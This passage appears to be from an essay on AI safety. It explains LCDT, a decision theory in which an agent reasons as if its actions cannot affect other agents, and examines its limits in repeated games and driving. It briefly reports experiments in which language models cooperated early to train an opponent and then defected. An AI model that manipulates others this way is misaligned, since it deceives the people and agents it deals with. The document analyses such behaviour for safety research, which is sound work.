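All these methods try to give the learner a more accurate model of how others depend on it. In 2021, Adam Shimi and Evan Hubinger proposed the reverse with LCDT, a variant of CDT in which an agent reasons as if its action could not affect other agents. When it evaluates an action, it cuts the causal links from that action to anything it classifies as an agent, and uses its prior to predict what those agents will do. It still counts the action's effects on the rest of the world.

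LCDT is meant to make agents safer, because an agent that expects no one to react to what it does has no reason to deceive or manipulate anyone. In the experiments with language models, the shaper cooperated at first, which trained its opponent to keep cooperating while the shaper defected. An agent that planned by LCDT would see no benefit in those early rounds of cooperation, because it would not expect them to change the opponent.

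It would also assign no benefit to honest cooperation. In the repeated game, let c be the probability it gives to the other player cooperating. Because c does not depend on what the learner did in the previous round, it expects 3c from cooperating and 4c + 1 from defecting, so it always defects. Against a responsive player it earns 1.4 per round, while cooperating would have earned 2.7. A car that planned this way could not edge forward to find out whether a driver is attentive, because it would expect him to do the same thing whether or not it moved.

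A planner that ignores the effect of its own actions on people can't plan to influence them, but it also can't plan to avoid harming them through that influence. For example, a car that pulls out sharply may cause another driver to swerve into a cyclist. If the planner has removed the link between its own move and the driver's, it won't account for this accident.

Another difficulty is deciding what counts as an agent. People clearly do, but it is less clear whether a company, a trading program or a traffic light that responds to waiting cars does. The learner remains free to manipulate anything its model fails to label as an agent, but if the label covers too much, the learner can hardly plan at all. It is also hard to decide whether to count the learner's own later self. If that self counts as another agent, the learner can't expect a test to change what it does afterwards, so information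 has no value to it.

LCDT also doesn't stop other agents from predicting the agent's policy, because it changes only the agent's own reasoning. The player who reads policies would see that the agent always defects and would defect too, so the agent would get 1 per round.
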